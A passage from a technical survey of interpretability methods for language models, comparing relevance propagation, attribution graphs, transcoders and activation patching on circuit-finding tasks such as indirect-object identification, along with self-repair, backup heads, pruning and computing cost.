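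The two methods often disagreed. Their scores for heads and MLPs had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Their circuits for the same task shared 23% of the nodes that appeared in either one, while two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks shared 56%.

Li and Subramani then ablated each circuit and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from ablating a random set of nodes. The extra drop, as a share of the model's original accuracy, averaged 0.56 for EAP-IG's circuits and 0.11 for RelP's. With neurons as nodes, the figures were nearly equal, at 0.49 for EAP-IG and 0.50 for RelP.

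Some of the gap for heads and MLPs may be due to which components the circuits included. In Gemma 2 2B, an EAP-IG circuit for one example included on average at least 20 of the model's 26 MLPs, and removing that many would damage almost any behaviour. Across the five models, ablating a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits for other tasks. For RelP the difference was 5.4 points, so its circuits were slightly more specific to their tasks, though less important to them.

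This version of RelP also differed from the original in that it froze the attention weights, calculated its coefficients on the contrast input, and used the log-probability of the right answer instead of a difference between two logits. Any of these choices could change the ranking. The weak correlation shows that RelP's close match on IOI does not guarantee that its circuits will agree with those of other methods elsewhere. Without activation patching as a reference, we cannot tell which method was more accurate.

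Every test so far used pairs of inputs that someone had designed. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues leave free-form text, which has no natural contrast input, to future work. Arora and colleagues show that the formula can be used without a contrast input by setting n(x′) to zero, which turns the score into ordinary LRP relevance with its sign reversed. The researcher then doesn't have to write a second sentence, but can no longer use it to control which differences count.

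## Relevance scores for neurons, edges and weights

A circuit consists of edges as well as nodes. A node's relevance measures its share of the output but doesn't show which earlier nodes produced its value. To find these edges, one can start the backward pass from a neuron inside the model instead of from the output. The same rules then divide that neuron's activation among the earlier neurons that produced it.

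Arora and colleagues use this to build circuits of MLP neurons in Llama. They apply their frozen-attention version of RelP and call the modified model a replacement model. On the input under study, it has the same activations and logits as the original model, and only its gradients differ. The frozen values would be wrong for any other input, so each input needs its own replacement model.

### From scores to edges

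Let s be a source neuron and t a target neuron in a later layer, with activations v(s) and v(t). The contribution of s to t is

edge(s → t) = v(s) · ∂v(t)/∂v(s)

where the gradient comes from the replacement model. If the source's activation is 2 and the target rises by 1.5 for each unit of it, the source contributes 3.

This number is in units of the target's activation, so it can't be compared between targets. A contribution of 3 hardly matters if the target has little effect on the answer. Arora and colleagues therefore convert it into a flow:

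flow(s → t) = [edge(s → t) / v(t)] · R(t)

The fraction is the source's share of the target's activation, and R(t) is the target's relevance to the output. The flow is the part of the output score that passes along this edge.

Dividing by the target's activation also corrects the sign. Neurons in gated MLPs can have negative activations that help the right answer. Suppose the target has an activation of −4 and a relevance of 2, and the source contributes −3 to that activation. The source supplies three-quarters of an activation that helps the right answer, so the flow is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5.

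An ordinary gradient from s to t covers every route between them, including those through neurons in intermediate layers. Suppose s has an activation of 2. Each unit of s's activation adds 0.5 to t directly and 1.5 to an intermediate neuron m, and each unit of m's activation adds 2 to t. Then m has an activation of 3, and t has an activation of 1 + 6 = 7.

| Gradient at intermediate MLPs | s → t | m → t | Sum |
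|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped (direct contributions) | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Left open (total contributions) | 7 | 6 | 13 |

Stopping the gradient at intermediate MLPs treats the output of m as a constant. This excludes the route through m from the edge between s and t, but the graph still contains that route as two separate edges, s → m and m → t. Without the stop, the 6 units that pass through m count twice. Total contributions instead measure how much of the target's value traces back to the source by any route.

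Llama's linear layers have no biases, so the direct contributions from all earlier neurons and the token embeddings sum exactly to the target's activation. The flows into a neuron likewise sum to its relevance. In a pruned circuit, the flows will not sum to the neuron's relevance, and the difference shows how much of the neuron's input the circuit leaves out.

A "direct" edge in these graphs can still pass through attention heads, because the heads are not nodes. The edge includes everything the heads carry from one token position to another, but it doesn't show which heads were involved or why they attended to the source position.

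### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues tested these scores on four sentence templates for subject-verb agreement. They scored nodes on 300 sentence pairs per template and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others, setting every node outside the circuit to its average activation.

Circuit size depends heavily on what counts as a neuron. Each of the model's 32 MLPs has 14,336 neurons, whose activations it combines into an output vector with 4,096 entries. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had treated the entries of the output vector as neurons and found that SAE features gave much smaller circuits. Arora and colleagues used the activations instead, and the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100. They attribute this to the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately and so encourages the model to keep meaningful quantities in individual neurons. The individual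 entries of the output vector have no comparable pressure to be meaningful.

When Arora and colleagues scored nodes with integrated gradients, SAE features still had a small advantage over neurons, but this advantage disappeared with RelP. With RelP, about 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 at each token position, gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had needed far more neurons for the same kind of task in Pythia-70M. The two studies used different models and may also have defined neurons differently.

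The figure of 200 covers only the MLPs' part of the task. Because the nodes were all MLP neurons, the attention heads stayed active no matter which neurons the circuit included. Those heads have to carry information about the subject to the verb's position, so the complete mechanism is larger than the circuit.

Arora and colleagues also tested scores that use zero in place of a contrast input. Neurons again gave much smaller circuits than the other node types they tested, and RelP needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. The ranking was the same when they set the ablated activations to zero instead of the average. The task score still compared the right verb form with the wrong one, so someone had to specify the wrong answer.

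The edge experiment started with the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible edges between them on each example. It kept the edges with the largest flows and dropped any neuron that lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. With direct contributions, the circuit reached more than 80% faithfulness using 10% of the candidate edges. Total contributions and integrated gradients both did worse at every circuit size. Total contributions probably did worse because they give a large score to an edge whose effect mostly passes through other neurons.

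Arora and colleagues say this circuit has about 100,000 edges, although 10% of their stated maximum is 50,000. Either way, it has at least 50 edges for each of the original neurons, far too many to read one by one.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In the second study, Arora and colleagues examined whether such a circuit can be understood. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this one, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They traced the sum of the five highest logits and kept the neurons whose relevance was at least 0.5% of that sum, except for 12 that they excluded by hand.

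For the Dallas question this left 257 neurons, each with an existing automatic description of what it responds to. Of these, 23 with especially meaningful descriptions were picked out and sorted into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". An earlier study of a different model had found the same six groups using learned features instead of neurons.

They tested the groups by steering, which means multiplying the neurons' activations by a constant and letting the model recompute the rest. Steering any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. They chose a multiplier from −4 to 4 separately for each group, which made it easier to find one that worked.

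A test on one neuron is more convincing, because it used the same range of multipliers on all 50 questions. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had the highest relevance in the "say a capital" group, and its description was about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. On most questions, steering this neuron alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The model had apparently computed the state but no longer went from the state to its capital.

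Choosing 23 neurons out of 257 by hand relies heavily on the researcher's judgement. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. For each neuron, it calculates how much of the activation comes from each input token and how much the neuron contributes to each possible answer. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. A language model describes each group, and another model checks the description by using it to predict the group's scores.

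On the capitals questions, ADAG sorted the neurons into 64 groups. The model originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero reduced this to 52.7%, and removing a group that promotes the names of capitals made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Of the 25 groups that Arora and colleagues list for this question, 22 left "Austin" at 94% or higher when removed. The few groups with large effects have labels that fit those effects.

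On eight groups that people had assembled by hand, the language model's automatic descriptions of which inputs activate a group scored about as well as a human expert's (0.774 versus 0.779), and its descriptions of the group's effects on the output scored better (0.812 versus 0.648). Each score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. The comparison was uneven because the language model's score was the best of 20 attempts at each description.

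ADAG also found groups of neurons involved in the same model's responses to a prompt that elicits harmful advice about leftover pills 28% of the time. Setting one group of 13 neurons to zero raised the rate to 88%, though about a fifth of the responses also became incoherent.

### Attribution graphs with learned features

The study that first found the six groups used attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Like LRP, the method freezes the attention weights and normalization divisors, but it handles the MLPs by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce their outputs using a small number of active features at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of the MLP at that layer and every later one.

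With attention and normalization frozen, everything between two features is linear, and the edge formula is nearly the same as for neurons:

edge(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

Here a(s) is the source feature's activation, and w is the sum over all linear routes from what the source writes to what the target reads. The gradients stop at the MLPs, so these are direct contributions. They sum to the target's input before its activation function, whereas in a neuron graph they sum to the activation itself. Feature graphs don't need a half rule, because a feature reads the residual stream through one linear step rather than a product of two linear steps.

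Both kinds of graph omit the causes of attention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the direct effects in transcoder graphs are exact but don't include a feature's influence on attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which a small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost no influence from "National". They suspect that "National" mainly affects where the heads attend.

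Researchers train transcoders mainly because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Training one takes a lot of compute, and the result imitates the MLPs imperfectly. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on only half of a set of test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher on easier text.

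For an individual graph, Ameisen and colleagues add an "error node" for the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder misses. The graph then reproduces the original activations exactly, but error nodes have no inputs, so a path traced back to one stops there. Exact activations don't guarantee that the transcoder computes them the way the model does. To check this, they changed features and compared the results with the graph's predictions, which were usually right in general direction, with some deviations. Neuron graphs use the model's own MLPs, so they need no error nodes, but their frozen gates can also make them wrong about the effects of a change.

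Ameisen and colleagues say that neurons could replace the transcoder in their method and still give useful insights. Newer evidence suggests that neurons and transcoder features often overlap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found many features that closely match a single neuron in both input and output. In late layers, these features accounted for more than half of all feature activity. They also tended to reappear when a transcoder was retrained from a different random start, while the other features varied more.

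Neurons did better than transcoders on some measures and worse on others. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and trained a small linear correction for their combined output. This disturbed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, even though it reproduced the MLPs' outputs less accurately. Transcoders were much better at detecting specific two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature had its strongest activation on that phrase, compared with almost none of the phrases for neurons. Neuron-like features were much rarer in early layers, so the case for using neurons is weaker there.

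Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, asked a language model to group the nodes of neuron and transcoder graphs by meaning. The graphs came from Gemma 2 2B answering 100 questions about capitals. The language model could place 60.2% of the transcoder features in a group but only 21.6% of the neurons. This gap is partly due to graph size, since the neuron graphs had about 148 nodes each and the transcoder graphs about 45. The number of grouped nodes per graph was similar, at 32 neurons and 27 features. But some neuron graphs lacked an important step. For example, the neuron graph for the question about Burlington had no group for Vermont, while the transcoder graph did.

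### Scoring and removing weights

LRP can also score the model's weights. In a linear layer, the relevance that input i gets from output j passes through a single weight, so the same quantity can serve as that weight's score:

R(wᵢⱼ) = (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, average these scores over a set of reference texts and set the least relevant weights to zero. If the model can still do the task, the remaining weights are the circuit. Because the model uses the same weights for every text, this circuit does not depend on the input as a graph of activations does. Reference texts from one task identify the weights for that task, while a broad sample of web text shows which weights the model can do without in general.

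The researchers looked for an IOI circuit in OPT-125M, a model about the size of GPT-2 small, using six reference sets of 128 sentences each. They compared LRP with ordinary gradients and with Wanda, a pruning method that multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the activations it receives. For MLP weights, LRP and Wanda both found much smaller working circuits than gradients did, and LRP's were the smallest. They ran each method in its best setting, removing the same share of weights from every row of a weight matrix for Wanda and ranking weights across the whole model for LRP and gradients. LRP also did best when they removed whole neurons, though these circuits were larger than the ones found by removing individual weights.

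None of the methods worked well on attention heads. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues conclude that all of the model's heads must work together on the task. This would be surprising, given that Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit in GPT-2 small uses only 26 of 144 heads. A more likely reason for the poor results is that pruning a head amounts to zero ablation, which Wang and colleagues had found noisy.

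LRP had no clear advantage for general compression. The table shows the perplexity of three models on Wikipedia text after half the weights in their linear layers were removed. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Method of choosing weights | TinyLlama | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 7.98 | 5.48 | 6.13 |
| Smallest weights | 24.42 | 16.13 | 206.82 |
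| Wanda | 11.52 | 6.94 | 9.86 |
| LRP | 11.85 | 7.14 | 9.82 |

Wanda also kept slightly more accuracy than LRP on reasoning and question-answering tasks in all three models. These results used 128 reference texts. LRP's scores varied more from text to text and improved with a larger sample. With 8,192 texts, LRP gave a perplexity of 11.35 on TinyLlama. LRP also concentrates its high scores on fewer weights than Wanda does, which helps isolate the parts needed for one narrow task but is less useful for deciding which half of a model to keep.

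The same scores can identify harmful components to remove. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues calculated relevance on 93 prompts that led OPT-125M to write highly toxic text, and again on ordinary web text. They removed the 100 neurons that mattered most to the toxic responses relative to the ordinary text, about 0.3% of the total. Average toxicity fell, and the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Removing about 7,000 individual weights similarly reduced repetition in its output. They measured the prompt-by-prompt results on the same prompts they used to choose the neurons and weights, so these results do not show how well either correction works on new prompts.

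## Contribution to an output and counterfactual effect on it

Suppose GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a logit 3 higher than "John". A researcher can split this gap into contributions from the model's components, which add up to 3. A head's counterfactual effect is how far the gap would fall if that head's output were different.

Measuring a head's counterfactual effect requires choosing what the head writes instead, and measuring its contribution requires choosing a rule for dividing nonlinear results among their inputs. If the output is a weighted sum and the replacement is zero, the two numbers are equal. For example, in 2a + 5b with a = 3, a contributes 6, and setting a to zero lowers the output by 6. Most of a transformer is not a weighted sum, so the two numbers can differ a great deal.

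### Small cases

Redundancy is the simplest cause. Let two heads each supply 3 to something whose output cannot exceed 3:

min(3 + 3, 3) = 3

The heads play identical roles, so an even division gives each 1.5. Removing one changes nothing, because the other still supplies the full 3, but removing both takes the output to 0. A sweep that patches one head at a time would find neither. ACDC would delete whichever head it tested first, and the other would then become essential. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that choices like this explain why repeated searches return different circuits that work equally well. When parts multiply, as in the earlier product example, the effects of single removals instead add up to more than the output.

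Saturation can produce the same result with only one head. If the head supplies 6 under the same cap of 3, it contributes the whole 3, but replacing the 6 with 4 does not change the output. Only a replacement below 3 would. The gradient at 6 is also zero, so attribution patching would give the head a score of zero.

A key can have a large effect on an attention head's output without contributing to it. For example, a head that puts a weight of 0.9 on a position with the value 10 and a weight of 0.1 on a position with the value 0 outputs 9. If a different key at the first position swapped the weights, the output would be 1, so changing the key has an effect of 8. A method that freezes attention divides the 9 between the two values and assigns no contribution to the key. This correctly explains where the 9 came from, but not why the head attended to the first position.

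Suppression can also make a component's contribution differ from its counterfactual effect. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024), an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. The early component's direct contribution is x, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3x because the subtraction disappears too. This mismatch comes from counting only direct contributions. A method can avoid it by also attributing the later component's −0.7x to the early component, which gives a total contribution of 0.3x.

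Some components also do the same thing on every input. If a head adds 2 to the score on both the original and the contrast sentence, its contribution is 2, but patching it doesn't change the score, while setting it to zero lowers the score by 2.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Redundancy in real models is harder to detect than in the min example, because a spare component may do little until the main one fails. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three heads that copy the right name in the IOI circuit, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and might lead it to develop backup components.

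McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. On 1,209 factual prompts, they measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the most likely token. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the effect on that logit. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. They had expected it to fall by at least that much, since ablating a layer should also disrupt any later layers that depend on it. Instead, a later attention layer often increased its contribution, and late MLPs that had been lowering the top token's logit lowered it less. Around the middle of the network, these responses offset about 70% of the drop in the logit.

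McGrath and colleagues use a toy equation to distinguish two ways that removing x can leave an output y = x + f unchanged. Under erasure, f is always −x, so y is 0 with or without x. Under self-repair, f is 0 while x is intact and supplies the missing value when x is removed. A backward trace through the ordinary run can account for an erasing component, which is active in that run. But no decomposition of the ordinary run can reveal a pure backup, because it contributes nothing until x is removed.

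*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) found that only some of the IOI backup heads change their effect when the copying heads are ablated. Three had about the same effect either way. They were already helping in the intact model, so a decomposition could find them. Among the others, patching head 10.2 lowered the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the ablation. Head 11.2 normally hurt the task but began to help after the ablation.

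Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of their models. They ablate a head and define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many later-layer heads in several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

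Part of this repair needs no other head or MLP. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. With S for the divisor before ablation and S′ for the divisor after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in contribution

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets almost 40% of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalization offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average.

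Decompositions hold the normalization divisor fixed, so they leave out any repair that comes from a change in it. This omission may not matter, because Rushing and Nanda regard such repair as a side effect of how ablation changes the size of the residual stream. Their results also depend on the type of ablation. Setting the output of one head in Pythia-160M to zero reduced the divisor on every token they examined, while replacing it with the head's output on other text reduced the divisor on 91% of them. With another head, zero ablation could raise the logit that the head was supporting.

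Self-repair leaves it unclear what a head's true effect is. McGrath and colleagues ask whether to attribute the output to the original layer or to the components that would replace it. This ambiguity may do only limited harm to circuit finding. Rushing and Nanda point out that researchers only need to decide whether a head belongs in the circuit, and a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out after partial repair. The risk of misjudging a head is greater for borderline heads and for narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete, as with the copying heads in IOI.

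### Heads that lower the right answer

The two negative heads in the IOI circuit are a real case of suppression. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) explains what one of them, head 10.7, does in ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. In IOI the copied word is the right answer, so the same behaviour lowers the right answer's logit.

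The head's contribution to the IOI score is therefore negative, and a decomposition that keeps signs can easily find it. McDougall and colleagues warn that methods that look only for positive contributions will miss such heads. Ablation results are harder to interpret, because the negative heads' output depends on the copying heads. Ablating the copying heads removes the copied name, so the negative heads have less to suppress, and this accounted for 39% of the resulting self-repair. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the effect of patching head 10.7 can change sign. Patching it raised the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but lowered it by 0.27 after ablation of the copying heads.

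### Patching has more than one answer too

Patching can give quite different effects for the same head on the same pair of inputs, so there is no single patching effect that a decomposition should reproduce. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activation of head 9.9, a copying head, in the original run with its activation from the contrast run, the logit difference fell by 0.294. When they restored its original activation in the contrast run, the logit difference rose by 2.575. Head 9.9 ranks twelfth among the model's heads by the first measure and first by the second.

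The gap between the two results is an interaction term. With Y(r, h) for the score when the rest of the model runs on input r and the head has its activation from input h,

interaction = Y(x, x) − Y(x, x′) − Y(x′, x) + Y(x′, x′)

For 9.9 this is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281. It is negative because the head adds less when the other heads are also working. The same is true in the min example, where removing one head doesn't change the output, but adding it when both are missing raises the output by 3. The average of 0 and 3 is 1.5, which is the head's Shapley value. The same average for 9.9 is about 1.43. A contribution calculated this way is a summary of both patching results rather than an alternative to them.

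The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Removing them from the original run noticeably worsens the model's output, but restoring any one of them in the contrast run has almost no effect, because a contrast sentence with three different names contains no repetition to detect.

With that contrast input, the two directions of patching ranked GPT-2 small's heads quite differently, with a correlation of 0.509. The correlation was 0.919 when the contrast sentence only swapped the names, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction shrinks as the two inputs' activations become more alike. But a close contrast can miss heads in the circuit. With swapped names, none of the circuit's four induction heads ranked in the top 26, even though one of them, 5.5, ranked second with three different names.

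The type of ablation matters less in some cases. *Successor Heads* (2023) classifies the behaviour of a head that continues ordered sequences, such as days of the week. Succession made up 27% to 33% of the head's behaviour, depending on the type of ablation and on whether later components could respond to it. The share for copying, a minor role, varied proportionally more, from 6.2% to 11%.

The effects of single heads also do not predict the effects of groups. Patching all 144 heads lowered the IOI score by 3.68, but patching only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by about 4.8. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is working but push towards the wrong name when it is not.

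### Comparing LRP with leave-one-out

You et al. measured how far relevance scores for input tokens or pixels depart from leave-one-out effects, where the effect of a token or pixel is the fall in the predicted class's logit when it is removed. In a purely linear network, LRP gives exactly these effects. They looked for the LRP rules that break this agreement in attention.

One candidate is the equal split of products, which makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. In the networks trained on handwritten digits, AttnLRP's scores for the two orders correlated with each other at only 0.79, and with leave-one-out at 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both orders, but these correlated with leave-one-out at −0.37, so a method can be consistent and still measure something quite different from the effect of removal.

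The other candidate is AttnLRP's softmax rule. You et al. tested it on BERT-base with movie reviews, comparing AttnLRP with the older LRP rule that freezes attention weights. They also ran the same kind of token-removal test as Achtibat et al., in which a larger gap between the two curves is better.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Removal gap, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal gap, IMDB |
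|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| LRP, frozen attention | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Freezing attention more than doubled the correlation on SST but made almost no difference on the longer IMDB reviews. Even a correlation of 0.52 leaves most of the variation in the effects unexplained. Freezing removes both the softmax rule and the equal split between weights and values, so the comparison cannot show how much of the error each one causes.

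You et al. then froze attention in only some layers. On SST, freezing layers 7 to 12 gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than freezing all 12, while freezing layers 1 to 6 gave only 0.29. They conclude that the repair works best in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results support this less clearly. The best correlation, 0.30, came from freezing the first seven, eight or nine layers, and freezing only the last two lowered it to 0.20. They did not test a repair for the product rule, but they suggest treating a larger part of the attention block as one operation.

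The improvement on SST is consistent with the routing example, in which freezing attention misses the whole effect, because leaving out an influence can do less harm than estimating it badly. AttnLRP also does badly in the routing example if its softmax rule assigns the wrong amount to the key.

The removal gaps also cast doubt on leave-one-out as a standard. On IMDB, both LRP methods predicted the effect of removing many tokens far better than leave-one-out did. Reviewers usually express their opinion several times in a long review, so removing one word changes little, just as removing one head changes nothing in the min example. LRP is therefore not always wrong when it disagrees with leave-one-out.

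### Which quantity a circuit should track

Ferrando and Voita's objection that patching is subjective is one argument for contributions, since a decomposition describes the run that actually took place.

Patching can also put a model into states it would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle although both source points lie on it. Grant and colleagues also tested three common kinds of intervention on language models. In each case, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

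Such a state can activate pathways that are normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that this can mislead researchers, because patching one direction within an activation can change the output as predicted, but through a direction that the model does not normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that researchers dispute how often this happens in practice. It adds artificial pathways of this kind to pretrained models to test whether detectors can find them.

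These are reasons to patch carefully more than to stop patching. Grant and colleagues stress that an unnatural activation leaves many conclusions intact if its unusual features don't affect later layers. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, freezing normalization, or patching single paths. The charge of subjectivity applies to decomposition as well as patching. An experimenter's contrast sentence can at least be inspected, whereas a decomposition's choices are in its rules, and the choice between frozen attention and AttnLRP changed the results on nearly every model tested.

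The main argument for patching is that measuring a component's contribution does not show whether the model uses it. A head might write a large vector that no later component reads, and a score based on size would still count it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls interventions the gold standard for locating behaviour. Nur'aini and colleagues' results for CD-T show that contribution scores can mislead in practice, since removing heads with negative scores made the larger model worse instead of better.

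Some contributions, however, are also counterfactual effects in a model that cannot respond to the change. McGrath and colleagues show that a component's direct contribution to a logit equals the amount the logit would drop if a researcher set the component's output to zero and held every other component, and the final divisor, at their actual values. The same is true of the contributions LRP assigns to earlier components when freezing has made the rest of the network linear. This equivalence does not extend to scores like IFR's importance, which measures closeness to a sum, or to cases where LRP splits a product's relevance equally between its two factors.

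The choice therefore depends partly on which responses to allow, and that depends on the purpose of a circuit. A circuit is a set of components, and no score for single components can show that a set is right. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) illustrate this in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* with components that combine through XOR, an operation in which two identical inputs cancel out. One component supplies the correct answer, and two more supply the same irrelevant bit. Removing either of those two breaks the circuit, because nothing cancels the other. Each therefore looks essential when removed alone, but neither is needed, because removing both leaves the answer correct.

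Wang and colleagues tested sets of heads by removing the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, then checking whether the two performed alike. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small differences. Sets chosen step by step to expose a problem gave differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score, so the circuit was incomplete. Nobody can check every set, because a complete causal account of n components would take 2ⁿ runs, as *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes.

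Testing particular pairs is more practical. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested whether a copying head's effect on the IOI score stays the same when an S-inhibition head changes. They held the copying head's output at chosen values so that the upstream change could not alter it. The copying head's effect then changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, and a replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes. The S-inhibition head therefore seems to influence the copying head's effect mainly by changing what the copying head writes, and hardly at all by changing how much a given output affects the score. Kadu and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, and patching the heads one at a time could not have shown it.

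Contributions are better than patching for choosing candidates when several active components do the same job, while patching is better when a component works by changing attention patterns. Testing the chosen set still requires ablating several components together.

### Using a contrast input in a decomposition

Much of the disagreement arises because a decomposition usually explains a whole score, while patching explains a difference between two inputs. A researcher can bring them closer by decomposing both scores and subtracting. With f for the score and cᵢ for the contribution of component i,

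f(x) − f(x′) = Σᵢ [cᵢ(x) − cᵢ(x′)]

A head that contributes 2 on both inputs now gets 0, as it does under patching. This is why the generic heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the routes for contrast sentences. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks attention heads by this kind of difference, measured in how strongly each head writes towards one answer over another. It then ablates or patches the selected heads together. The differences may not add up to the effect of that intervention, because normalization and later components can be nonlinear.

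Subtracting contributions between two runs can locate a change without identifying its cause. In the routing example, the value of 10 contributes 9 on the original input and 1 after the key changes. Subtraction attributes the whole difference of 8 to the value, even though the value is the same in both runs. If the rest of the network is linear, 8 is the right score for the head as a whole, but within the head it should be attributed to the key.

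The alternative is to use the contrast input within a single decomposition, as RelP does, by multiplying each activation's change by a coefficient from the original run. The unchanged value now correctly gets 0. The key's score depends on how the method treats attention:

| Treatment of attention | Estimated effect of changing the key |
|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 0 |
| Gradient at the original input | 4.0 |
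| Gradient averaged over the path between the inputs | 8 |
| Actual effect | 8 |

The ordinary gradient recovers only half of the effect because softmax is fairly flat at a weight of 0.9 and steeper between 0.9 and 0.1. In the min example, LRP does better than the gradient. When both heads are at zero on the contrast input, LRP gives each head a score of 1.5, whereas the gradient gives each a score of zero. The LRP scores add up to the effect of removing both heads.

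A contrast input still cannot reveal a response that occurs in neither run. If a backup head stays inactive on both inputs, a researcher will find it only by disabling the heads it replaces.

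## Computing cost compared with patching

Papers on decomposition often present speed as a main advantage, reporting that their method is a hundred times faster than patching or takes seconds instead of hours. The size of this advantage depends on which form of patching they compare it with. Measured times also depend on the hardware, the code and the batch size, so a fairer comparison starts with how many times each method runs the model.

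### Counting passes in GPT-2 small

A forward pass computes the model's output. A backward pass computes gradients and typically takes about twice as much arithmetic. Patching every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 forward passes per example, plus one ordinary pass on the original input and one on the contrast input.

Patching every edge takes far more computation. Each head has three inputs (the query, key and value), each of which reads from the embedding and from every head and MLP in earlier layers. That makes 31,320 edges into heads, plus 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output, for a total of 32,491. Conmy and colleagues give 32,923 because they also count the 432 links that join each head to its own query, key and value. Counting one input per head instead of three reduces the total to 11,611.

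The table gives the count for one example in GPT-2 small, with five steps for integrated gradients.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Number of passes grows with | Main memory need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, heads | 146 | 0 | Heads | Contrast activations |
| Exact patching, edges | 32,493 | 0 | Edges | Contrast activations |
| ACDC | Up to 32,493 | 0 | Edges | Contrast activations |
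| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 | Neither heads nor edges | Activations from both inputs |
| Integrated gradients, moving the input | About 5 | About 5 | Steps | Activations from both inputs |
| Integrated gradients, moving activations | About 60 | About 60 | Steps × layers | Activations from both inputs |
| IFR | 1 | 0 | Neither heads nor edges | Activations from one input |
| CD-T, first round | About 145 | 0 | Heads | Under three times a forward pass |
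| LRP | 1 | 1 | Neither heads nor edges | Activations from one input |
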